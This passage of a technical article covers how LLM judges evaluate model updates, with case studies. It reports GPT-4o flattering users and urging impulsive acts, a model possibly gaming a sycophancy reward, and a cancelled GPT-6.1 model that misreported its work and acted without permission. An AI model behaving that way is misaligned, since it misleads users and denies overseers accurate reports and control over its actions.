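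This weakens Kaplan's finding that the 4-bit version was equivalent, because a judge that can't detect a difference will also rate the versions as equal. The two studies overlap, since the participants also rated explanations from quantised versions of Qwen2.5-7B. But explaining one's own answer is an unusual task, and even a good judge's ratings will correlate poorly with people's when the explanations are all similar in quality. The sensible conclusion is that Claude Sonnet 5 detected no loss in the 4-bit version on those 220 prompts.

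### When the judge itself changes

All these controls require the judge to stay the same throughout the comparison. For a single release, the team can ensure this by scoring the old, rewritten and new answers together. If the team has changed judges since the last release, it must also check whether its old controls are still valid.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* distinguishes three ways a new judge can differ from the old one. It may be stricter or more lenient throughout, it may rank answers differently, or it may stop distinguishing between them. When Qwen 3.6 replaced Qwen 3.5, for example, scores for research proposals rose by a third of a standard deviation, and 37% of the top 30% were different proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 stopped distinguishing between proposals, giving 93% of them the same score. Its written reasons did not reveal this, because they were still specific to each proposal.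 When asked only to list defects, the model still found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones.

A judge that gives nearly every answer the same score will pass every null test, and in an equivalence test it will make the new version look equivalent to the old one however bad the new version is. Only a positive control would expose the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends about 200 test calls on a fixed set of examples before a new judge scores anything important. If the scores no longer spread out, the team shouldn't use the judge. If the ranking has changed by more than the judge's normal variation, the team has to score everything again. If only the average has moved, a simple adjustment is enough.

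Teams that monitor a product continuously can't score everything on one day. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of human-labelled answers, called anchors, into the stream for the current judge to score. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed.

The difficulty is that a team looking at the data every day gives chance many opportunities to trigger an alarm. When Li repeated a standard significance test after every new anchor score, it raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's method instead treats the evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets that the gap has shifted. For one criterion and one direction, the gambler starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

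$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i (g_0 - g_i)$$

where $g_0$ is the original average gap, $g_i$ the latest one and $\lambda_i$ the size of the bet, fixed before the result is known. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the winnings ever reach $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, no matter how often the team checks. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the alarm goes off at 20 times the stake. In Li's main tests this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never blamed the product for it.

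A judge may also change while its name stays the same. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) had GPT-4o choose between an AI agent's answers, and the agent shifted towards the ways of answering that won. In May 2026, the preferences the agent learned on one kind of task carried over strongly to another in all eight runs. In June, with the same dated GPT-4o version and the same procedure, the measured carry-over was exactly zero in all eight runs.

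The evidence doesn't establish Liu's conclusion that OpenAI had silently updated the model. Both batches went through an intermediary's service instead of directly to OpenAI, and the May pattern returned when Liu repeated the test through another intermediary on 27 June. An exact zero in every run could also mean that the verdicts never reached the agent, leaving it nothing to learn from. When a judge reverses a team's results, noticing in time matters more to the team than finding the cause. Scoring the same answers in every batch would reveal a change in the judge's scores, whether it came from the model, the intermediary or the team's own software.

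## Checking and correcting the judge against human ratings

Control comparisons test a judge on answers whose faults the team planted or ruled out, so they can't measure how well it handles the mistakes a new version makes by itself. To measure that, people have to rate some of the same answers as the judge. The team then has to choose how to compare the two sets of ratings, and the choice matters because a judge can look excellent on one measure and useless on another.

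### Agreement, correlation, offset and the size of a difference

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and people give the same verdict. It misleads when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose that 5% of the invented health assistant's answers lack a required fact. A judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time and never finds a loss. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

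$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the raters gave verdicts independently at their usual rates. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0. A judge that finds 70% of the losses and wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers has lower raw agreement (about 94%) but a kappa of 0.50.

For all 21 judges that *Reliability without Validity* tested on the MT-Bench questions, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. One verdict must have been much more common than the others to produce this gap, although the paper attributes it to a balanced mix of verdicts. Three equally common verdicts would match by chance a third of the time, which would put Gemini's kappa at 0.77, but its published figures imply chance agreement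 of about 69%.

For scores on a scale, a simple model shows what each measure can detect. Let $H$ be the human rating of an answer and $J$ the judge's score:

$$J = a + bH + \text{noise}$$

The offset $a$ raises or lowers all the judge's scores equally, and $b$ stretches or shrinks the differences between them. Without noise, the correlation between $J$ and $H$ is 1 for any offset and any positive $b$, and so is the rank correlation, which compares only the order. Subtracting the old version's mean score from the new one's cancels the offset but not $b$, so a judge can correlate perfectly with human ratings and still overstate the difference between versions by a factor of three.

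Teams need more than a correlation with human ratings to check a judge. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges, and 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings. Only 27 of those 36 also passed a test that compared their kappa with the kappa between human annotators, which averaged 0.80.

Repeatability is an even weaker guide. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small local LLM judges score 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each LLM judge scored every answer three times.

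| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Identical score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average offset from people | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Correlation on factual questions | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Correlation on maths questions | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The human ratings correlated with one another at 0.97 on average, so human inconsistency can't explain the result. Subtracting the offset would correct each judge's average but wouldn't help it tell good answers from bad. The two judges agreed with each other (0.53) more than either did with people, so checking one judge against the other would have given false reassurance. Both judges are small by current standards, and a tiny GPT-2 model wrote the answers, so the correlations shouldn't be applied to today's leading judges.

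### When the judge exaggerates a difference

Asjad (2026) measured the stretch on computer code in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*. A decompiler reconstructs source code from a finished program, but the result is hard to read, with variable names like "iVar1". Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote such code with descriptive names and comments. An LLM judge and a human volunteer then rated the usefulness of both versions in 20 pairs, on a scale from 1 to 5.

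| | Raw code | Rewritten code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| LLM judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The judge ranked the code much as the volunteer did, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but the difference it found was 2.8 times as large. Almost all of their disagreement was about the raw code. Asjad doesn't claim the volunteer was right. The volunteer had no experience of this kind of work and gave the same rating only 25% of the time when shown four of the pairs again. An expert's ratings might have been closer to the judge's or further from them.

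The health assistant's 0.3-point equivalence bound is in the judge's points, which may not equal points on the human scale. With a stretch of 2.8, a difference of 0.3 on the judge's scale would be only about 0.1 on the human one. The stretch can also depend on what changed. In the invented positive control, deleting a warning from every answer lowered the judge's mean by 0.1. If pharmacists rated those answers 1.5 points lower, the judge's scores would show only a fifteenth of the loss, yet the same judge might exaggerate a difference in layout. The team should therefore have people rate the control answers too, and compare the judge's difference with the human one separately for style and for missing facts.

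### A high average can hide failure on the answers that changed

An update often leaves most answers nearly unchanged, and these are usually easy to judge. If 90% of answers are nearly unchanged, and the judge is right on 98% of those but only 60% of the rest, its overall accuracy is still about 94%.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges with a basic prompt were 96.6% accurate on a classification task but only 61.8% on its ambiguous items, which accounted for 359 of the 406 errors. A prompt with longer examples raised accuracy on the ambiguous items to 66.3% but lowered overall accuracy to 96.0%. A team choosing between these two prompts by overall accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on ambiguous items.

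A judge's errors can also be mostly in one direction. An LLM judge of legal answers in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, so it measured accuracy at 62%, while human ratings put it at 72%. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but not specific enough for the judge to accept. An update that deliberately shortens answers will probably produce more answers like these.

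Agreement also varies between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used the majority vote of three LLM judges to assess replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The vote's overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.74, but it ranged from 0.97 for a missing referral to 0.34 for embellishment. These judges could therefore be trusted to check whether a health assistant refers users to a doctor, but not whether it embellishes.

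*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) found that human and judge scores differed most on safety. Three annotators and two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored 242 customer-service conversations in retail and telecoms. On safe handling of irreversible actions in telecoms, the annotator whose scores served as the baseline averaged 0.99 out of 1, while the judges averaged 0.20 and 0.19. The other two annotators also scored far above the judges. The gap was smaller in retail, where the baseline annotator averaged 0.69 and the judges 0.51 and 0.43.

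Singh and colleagues link the telecoms gap to conversations in which the agent handed a risky request to a member of staff. The judges sometimes credited the agent for caution and sometimes marked it down for not finishing the task. Judges could be just as inconsistent in scoring a health assistant that refers users to a pharmacist. If the referrals are new, the judge could report an intended change as a loss of safety.

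Singh and colleagues also argue that people and judges mostly agree on which metrics are high and which are low, and that rescaling could correct much of the remaining disagreement. For GPT-4.1 in retail, the correlation across ten metrics was 0.91. But one metric counts conversational turns and has much larger values than the others. Without it, the published averages correlate at only about 0.70. In telecoms, the correlation was 0.30 with all ten metrics included, and they acknowledge that rescaling alone is unlikely to be enough there.

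Averaging over many answers cancels random errors. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges assessed 4,000 comparisons between nine systems. Their median kappa with human votes was only 0.22, yet two of the judges ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people did. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also reports much better agreement on averages per model than on single answers, where correlations ran from 0.14 to 0.60. However, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* notes that a ranking of nine systems can't show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic. A bias against one register is systematic, so a developer can't rule it out just because the judge's ranking matches the human one.

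### Measuring how severe each rater is

Rasch models, long used to analyse tests and examiners, separate what a rater is judging from how strict the rater is. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied them to nine LLMs that rated social media comments for hate speech on ten questions. For each comment, the model describes the odds of choosing response $k$ over the next lower one:

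$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ is how much hatefulness the question requires, $\alpha$ is the rater's severity and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for that response. In this model, a rater with high severity is reluctant to call a comment hateful.

Sachdeva and Boudol fixed $\theta$ and $\delta$ at values calculated from human ratings, so that any difference between people and LLMs had to appear in the other terms. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median person, meaning they flagged comments more readily. Subtracting a constant would not fully correct their ratings, because 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question deviated significantly from the model's overall severity. The LLMs applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than expected, and most were more reluctant than expected to say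 that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

The LLM ratings also had a problem that agreement statistics didn't reveal. The LLMs agreed well with one another about violence, but their response thresholds for that question were out of order, so a higher rating didn't reliably mean a more violent comment.

The most useful extension for a developer is a term for how a rater's severity changes with the kind of text. Sachdeva and Boudol used one to measure how severity changed with the group a comment targeted, and found a significant shift in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. A developer could replace the target group with the register to test whether a judge becomes harsher when answers turn into plain prose. Sachdeva and Boudol did not test this, and their raters assessed comments written by people, not model outputs.

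With one judge and two versions, subtraction gives a rough equivalent. Suppose people rate both versions of the health assistant at 5.4 on average, while the judge gives the old one 5.6 and the new one 5.2. The judge is 0.2 points too generous to the old register and 0.2 too harsh to the new one:

$$(5.2 - 5.4) - (5.6 - 5.4) = -0.4$$

The shift accounts for the whole drop in the judge's score. Comparing the judge with people on a mixture of both versions would have shown an average offset of zero.

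### Drawing the human sample

The sample has to include every kind of answer for which the team wants to know the judge's error rate. For the health assistant, that means answers in both registers, as well as dose requests that the assistant declined and ones that it answered. A random sample would include too few of the rare kinds. If 5% of answers contain a quality loss, a random sample of 200 would include about ten of them. If the judge detects seven of those ten, its overall detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

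Oversampling the answers the judge flagged helps, provided people also rate some unflagged ones to count the losses the judge missed. If they rate every flagged answer and a random third of the rest, each unflagged answer in the sample counts three times in the calculation. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used this kind of weighting to check a model that searched police crash reports for documented pregnancies and harm to a fetus.

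A newer approach uses other LLMs to choose which answers people rate. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets and sends people the one where the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with those models on the full set. Compared with a random sample, this lowered the error in estimating the judge's agreement with people by 18.7% on average and cut the number of ratings needed by 32.5%. The saving reached about $1,040 on a medical dataset. But the method relies on disagreement between models resembling disagreement with people. If all the models prefer bullet points, a subset can match the full set perfectly without revealing that bias. A team testing a change of register should therefore divide the answers by version first and select within each group.

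Raters shouldn't know which version produced an answer or what score the judge gave it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* proposes an expert stage, not yet carried out, in which the experts don't see the judge's scores. Hiding the version is harder when one version writes lists and the other writes plain prose. Mixing in the style-only controls at least prevents raters from identifying the new version by its style.

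Raters also need the specification of the change. Without it, some will mark an answer down for leaving out background and others won't, and the team will mistake a disagreement about policy for noise. Raters can still record separately that they would have liked the background, so the company can see what its users are giving up.

At least two people should rate part of the sample independently, because their agreement shows how much agreement to expect from the judge. Two people who classified reasoning failures in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) had a kappa of 0.66 with each other, while an LLM judge had less than 0.10 with either of them. The task was therefore feasible, but the judge, with its original prompt, didn't classify failures the way the people did. Judges did as well as people in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), where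 their kappa with the human consensus was between 0.77 and 0.84 on three criteria, within the range for pairs of experts each time.

When human raters disagree widely, their ratings don't provide a stable target for correcting the judge. Singh and colleagues' annotators gave similar ratings on most metrics, but for one set of telecoms conversations their average counts of the turns needed to recover from an error were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. Fitting the judge to any one annotator would only copy that person's reading of the rubric, so the raters need better instructions first.

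Human rating is slow. Singh and colleagues' evaluators needed 24 to 36 minutes per conversation, so three people rating all 242 would need roughly 360 hours in total. Rating single health answers should be faster, but pharmacists' time costs more.

### Whose ratings count

Users, experts and policy annotators can each be right about different things, so averaging their ratings would produce a number with no clear meaning. Users are the best judges of whether an answer is easy to read and use. A pharmacist or doctor has to decide whether it is correct and includes every warning sign, and someone who knows the company's list has to decide whether a refusal follows the dose rule. Since users dislike refusals more than LLM judges do, calibrating the judge's refusal verdicts to users' votes would lead the team to count intended refusals as losses.

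Good reference material can replace some expertise. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the researchers rated answers using the official answer and the relevant legal documents, and reached a kappa of 0.88. A trained annotator could use the pharmacist's fact list to check for warning signs, but would have to pass any claim the list doesn't cover, such as an invented drug interaction, to the pharmacist.

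### Correcting the rate of flagged answers

When the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, human ratings can correct its total. Let sensitivity be the share of real losses that the judge flags and specificity the share of sound answers that it leaves unflagged. Flags come from both losses and sound answers, so the flagged rate follows the earlier formula for the share of answers that a judge passes, with losses taking the place of correct answers. Solving it for the true loss rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

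$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied this correction to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and added a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the two error rates. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human-rated ones, the 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval did about 95% of the time.

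The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the human-rated answers as on the ones it scores afterwards. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption because the judge and its prompt stay the same. But they also mention that length and style may influence a judge, and an update to the register changes both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it corrects a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of peer-review comments using 164 rated pairs. None of the 164 pairs compares two human reviewers, and the paper calls the transfer to human pairs "a plausible but untested assumption".

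### A worked case with a change of register

In this invented case, the health team runs 2,000 prompts through each version. The judge flags any answer that lacks a required fact or gets one wrong. The true loss rate is 5% for both versions, so the update did no harm. The judge finds 70% of the losses in either register. Its specificity is 0.95 on the old register but only 0.85 on the new one, because it wrongly flags some short, sound answers as incomplete.

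| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a real loss | 100 | 100 |
| Of those, flagged | 70 | 70 |
| Sound answers | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Of those, wrongly flagged | 95 | 285 |
| Total flagged | 165 (8.25%) | 355 (17.75%) |

The flagged rate has more than doubled. The team knows that raw rates are biased, so it applies the correction with the error rates it measured on the old version last year:

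$$\frac{0.1775 + 0.95 - 1}{0.70 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.1275}{0.65} \approx 19.6\%$$

For the old version the same error rates give 5%, which is right. The team would conclude that losses had almost quadrupled. With the specificity measured on the new register, the result is

$$\frac{0.1775 + 0.85 - 1}{0.70 + 0.85 - 1} = \frac{0.0275}{0.55} = 5\%$$

The outdated correction was worse than none, because it divided the extra flags by 0.65 and so turned a false rise of 9.5 points into one of 14.6. A change of register therefore requires a new calibration, even if the judge, its prompt and the questions stay the same. Overall agreement is only a weak sign of the problem, since it falls from 94% to 84%, which many teams would accept.

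The closest real evidence supports this. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared successive versions of coding agents and corrected each new version's score using the judge's error rates from the previous version. In 59 of 60 comparisons, the corrected difference was further from the truth than the uncorrected one. The judges were weak, with a typical sensitivity plus specificity minus one of 0.19 to 0.38. The correction divides by this number, and dividing by such a small number also magnifies sampling noise, so the 59 failures don't all come from changed error rates.

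Fiedler shows how large the error can be. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table gives the estimates based on one judge, Mistral Large.

| Method | Estimated difference, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
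| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate samples | +14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates more than doubled the estimated difference, which already had the wrong sign. Using separate error rates removed that confident mistake but made the interval too wide to be useful. Only the last method got the direction right, but its interval still missed the true value.

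### Combining many judge scores with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human ratings and uses the judge to adjust them. People rate a random sample of the new version's answers, and the judge scores both that sample and all the other answers. The estimate is

$$\text{human rate in the sample} + \lambda\,(\text{flagged rate overall} - \text{flagged rate in the sample})$$

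Suppose people find quality losses in 6% of 200 sampled answers, and the judge flags 20% of the sample but only 17.75% of all answers. The sample seems to contain slightly more bad answers than usual, so the estimate should be lower than 6%. The original method sets $\lambda$ to 1, which subtracts the full 2.25-point difference and gives 3.75%. A later version, PPI++, uses the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise, which for this judge is about 0.18 and gives 5.6%. The less the judge's verdicts correlate with people's, the closer $\lambda$ is to zero and the more the estimate depends on the human ratings alone.

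Fiedler considers a different kind of change from Lee and colleagues, which explains their apparent disagreement about which method is safer. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen still works when the true loss rate differs between the human-rated sample and the new answers, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. Fiedler shows that Rogan–Gladen fails when the judge's error rates differ between the two sets. Having humans rate a fresh random sample of the new version's answers protects against both problems, and prediction-powered inference is then usually more precise.

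With graded scores, another option is to fit a curve that converts each judge score to an expected human rating. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that this needed fewer human ratings than Rogan–Gladen on sets of verbose, terse and contrarian answers. But the curve method was off by up to 0.14 when the human-rated sample had the wrong share of good answers, while Rogan–Gladen stayed within 0.007.

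### When the judge adds little to the human ratings

If people are rating a random sample anyway, the team could use their ratings without the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge would be more precise. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be at least 85% when half the answers are bad. By the same formula, both have to be about 96% when only 5% of the answers are bad. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

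The table applies this to the invented case, assuming that people rate 200 random answers from the new version and the judge scores a very large number. The sharper judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, which a judge might achieve if asked a narrow question about each required fact.

| Method | Margin of error, original judge | Margin of error, sharper judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | ±3.0 points | ±3.0 points |
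| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.1 | ±2.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda = 1$ | ±5.2 | ±2.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best $\lambda$ | ±2.9 | ±1.9 |

Using thousands of the original judge's verdicts narrows the margin of error by at most a tenth of a point, and the Rogan–Gladen correction triples the margin. The team would gain more from improving the judge's question than from any correction. Specificity matters most here because sound answers greatly outnumber quality losses.

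No correction helps much when losses are very rare. *Counting the Uncounted* notes that when the true rate is near one in a thousand, a judge produces more false flags than there are real cases unless its specificity is nearly perfect. Correction also fails when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the known defect patterns in a company's transaction agents and reported no defects in one set of conversations. When the flagged rate is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, neither of which shows how many defects the judge missed.

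Whether a team needs new human ratings depends on what changed. If it replaced the judge, it can reuse the old ratings by having the new judge score the same answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, refitting a new judge's scores on 24 fixed examples raised agreement on which proposals to accept from 88% to 91%, though the test was too small to be conclusive. If the register changed, the team can't estimate the judge's new specificity from the old ratings. The style-only controls offer a cheap first estimate before the team pays for new ratings, since the judge shouldn't flag any rewritten answer that an expert has confirmed as sound. If it flags 15% of these answers, last year's specificity of 0.95 no longer applies.

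## Deciding whether to release: two updates whose tests missed a loss

After running control comparisons and collecting human ratings, a team still has to decide whether to release the update. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of updates that they released after good test results and withdrew within days. These cases show how a deliberate change in a model's manner can also reduce quality in a way that nobody had thought to measure. They can't show how well LLM judges work, because neither company states whether a judge scored any of the tests behind the release decisions.

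### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI meant its GPT‑4o update to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive and effective, according to its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes, including fresher data, new ways of using memory and user feedback, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write the kinds of response that earn high rewards, and users sometimes reward agreement.

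OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The company had run four kinds of check before the release:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
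| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no problem |
| A/B test on a small group of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful | Some testers found it slightly off |

None of these checks tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour explicitly discourage it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process didn't yet include their work. OpenAI doesn't state whether people, ordinary programs or LLM judges scored the offline evaluations.

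The experts' unease was hard to interpret. By OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But the update was supposed to change the personality, so a remark about tone could easily be mistaken for a comment on the intended change. The news site The Decoder summarises a different account from a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. In that account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too sycophantic and warned against it, but managers approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often. OpenAI had a warning in both accounts, though they differ on how clear it was.

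OpenAI decided to release the update because users reacted well to it in the A/B test. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the test counted thumbs-up ratings and the training had rewarded them. A model that had learned to please users would do well on the test whether or not its answers had improved.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check, and argues that researchers are used to trusting what they can measure over a gut feeling. He also says the new model may have been a better assistant for most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the good average scores may have been correct but still a poor basis for deciding whether to release it.

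The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every request). The full rollback to the previous version began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates.

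OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from the new measurements. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may partly have learned to produce what the scorer rewards. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These results are somewhat better evidence because they come from real conversations, though the scorer may have been the same. OpenAI doesn't state whether an LLM judge assigned these scores. It does report using LLM graders for other tests of GPT-5, and in October 2025 it used them to compare policy-breaking output from two versions of ChatGPT's default model.

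### Claude Code in April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for the user. Before releasing the model Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wanted to make it less wordy in Claude Code, so it added a line to the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the model had to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and "keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail".

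Several weeks of internal tests showed no regression, and Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating complaints, its engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The complaints that prompted the investigation had started in early March, so the length limits can't have caused the first ones. Anthropic traced the reports to three separate changes:

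| Change | In effect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Tests had shown slightly worse results with much less waiting, and users didn't want that trade |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
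| Length limits | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell, which the original tests hadn't shown |

Of the three changes, only the length limits were an intended change in style that caused a quality loss the tests missed. Anthropic knew that lowering effort would reduce quality somewhat, but misjudged how much users would mind. The caching change had an ordinary software bug that got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback.

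Anthropic doesn't specify what the evaluation that revealed the loss measured, how many evaluations it ran or who or what graded them. In an earlier guide to evaluations, Anthropic says it built tests of concision for Claude Code, so it could check whether answers got shorter. In the guide, Anthropic also warns against testing only the cases where a behaviour should occur. A concision test needs a counterpart with tasks that require a long answer. The length limits made an exception for such tasks, but it was evidently not enough.

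The original tests may have lacked the right tasks, or they may have been too small. Suppose that 3% means three percentage points, and that a tenth of the tasks change from pass to fail or the reverse when the prompt changes. To detect the drop 80% of the time, a suite would need about

$$\left(\frac{2.8}{0.03}\right)^2 \times 0.10 \approx 870$$

tasks. With 200 tasks it would detect the drop only about a quarter of the time.

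Running more evaluations also makes a false drop more likely. If each of 20 independent evaluations has a 5% chance of showing a false drop, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The chance that the same evaluation shows a false drop for two models is much lower, about 5% across all 20. The 3% result is therefore more credible than a drop in one model would have been, and the user complaints add to its credibility.

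Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It also promised gradual rollouts and a waiting period for changes that might reduce intelligence. In July, Willison asked the Claude Code team how sure it was that a prompt change improved the product (*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, 2026). Cat Wu of Anthropic replied that they didn't have "complete confidence". The team ranks users' complaints and builds an evaluation for each in turn, including one for when Claude Code stops partway through a job to ask whether to continue.

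That same month, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reported removing over 80% of the system prompt for its newest models "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". The tests Anthropic chose for the length limits had also shown no regression, though its tests had presumably improved since April. A coding test may not reveal whether users find the agent's explanations clear.

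### How much a good test result is worth

Both companies deliberately changed how a model communicates, and both released the change because their tests had found no loss. How reassuring that should be depends on whether the tests could have found one. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a loss before testing, $s$ the chance that the tests detect a loss if there is one, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm if there isn't. After a good result, the probability of a loss is

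$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose an update has a 20% chance of causing a quality loss, and the tests have a 5% false-alarm rate. A good result lowers the probability of a loss to 5% if the tests detect 80% of losses, but only to 19% if they detect 10%. If the possible loss is increased sycophancy, tests that don't measure sycophancy leave its probability at 20%, however many of them a company runs.

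A positive control gives an estimate of $s$ only for the kinds of loss that someone thought to plant. OpenAI could have rewritten good answers to be sycophantic and checked whether its scores fell, but someone would have had to think of sycophancy first. Comments from people are useful partly because people can notice problems that nobody thought to test for.

Some people will dislike almost any new style and complain whether or not the content got worse. This makes a rule that Lambert quotes from Jeff Bezos too strong for an intended change. The rule is that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, because the data tend to measure the wrong thing. It is better to ask the uneasy testers for the answers that bothered them and look for something those answers share besides the new style. If the model endorses a user's bad plan in all five of a tester's examples, the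 team has a hypothesis it can test.

A company can stop a release in time if it measures the quality at risk. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI cancelled the model in September 2026. The model had improved on laziness, but it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and persisting when it gets difficult. Pearl doesn't report how OpenAI scored either quality.

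### A decision table

The table below combines four results. The matched-register comparison is between the new version's answers and the old answers rewritten in the new style. In that comparison, "no loss" means the whole interval lies inside the equivalence bound. "Found" means the judge detected most of the planted losses without flagging many sound answers. The last row overrides the others.

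| Did the intended change appear? | Matched-register comparison | Planted losses | What people said | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No loss | Found | No loss | Release in stages |
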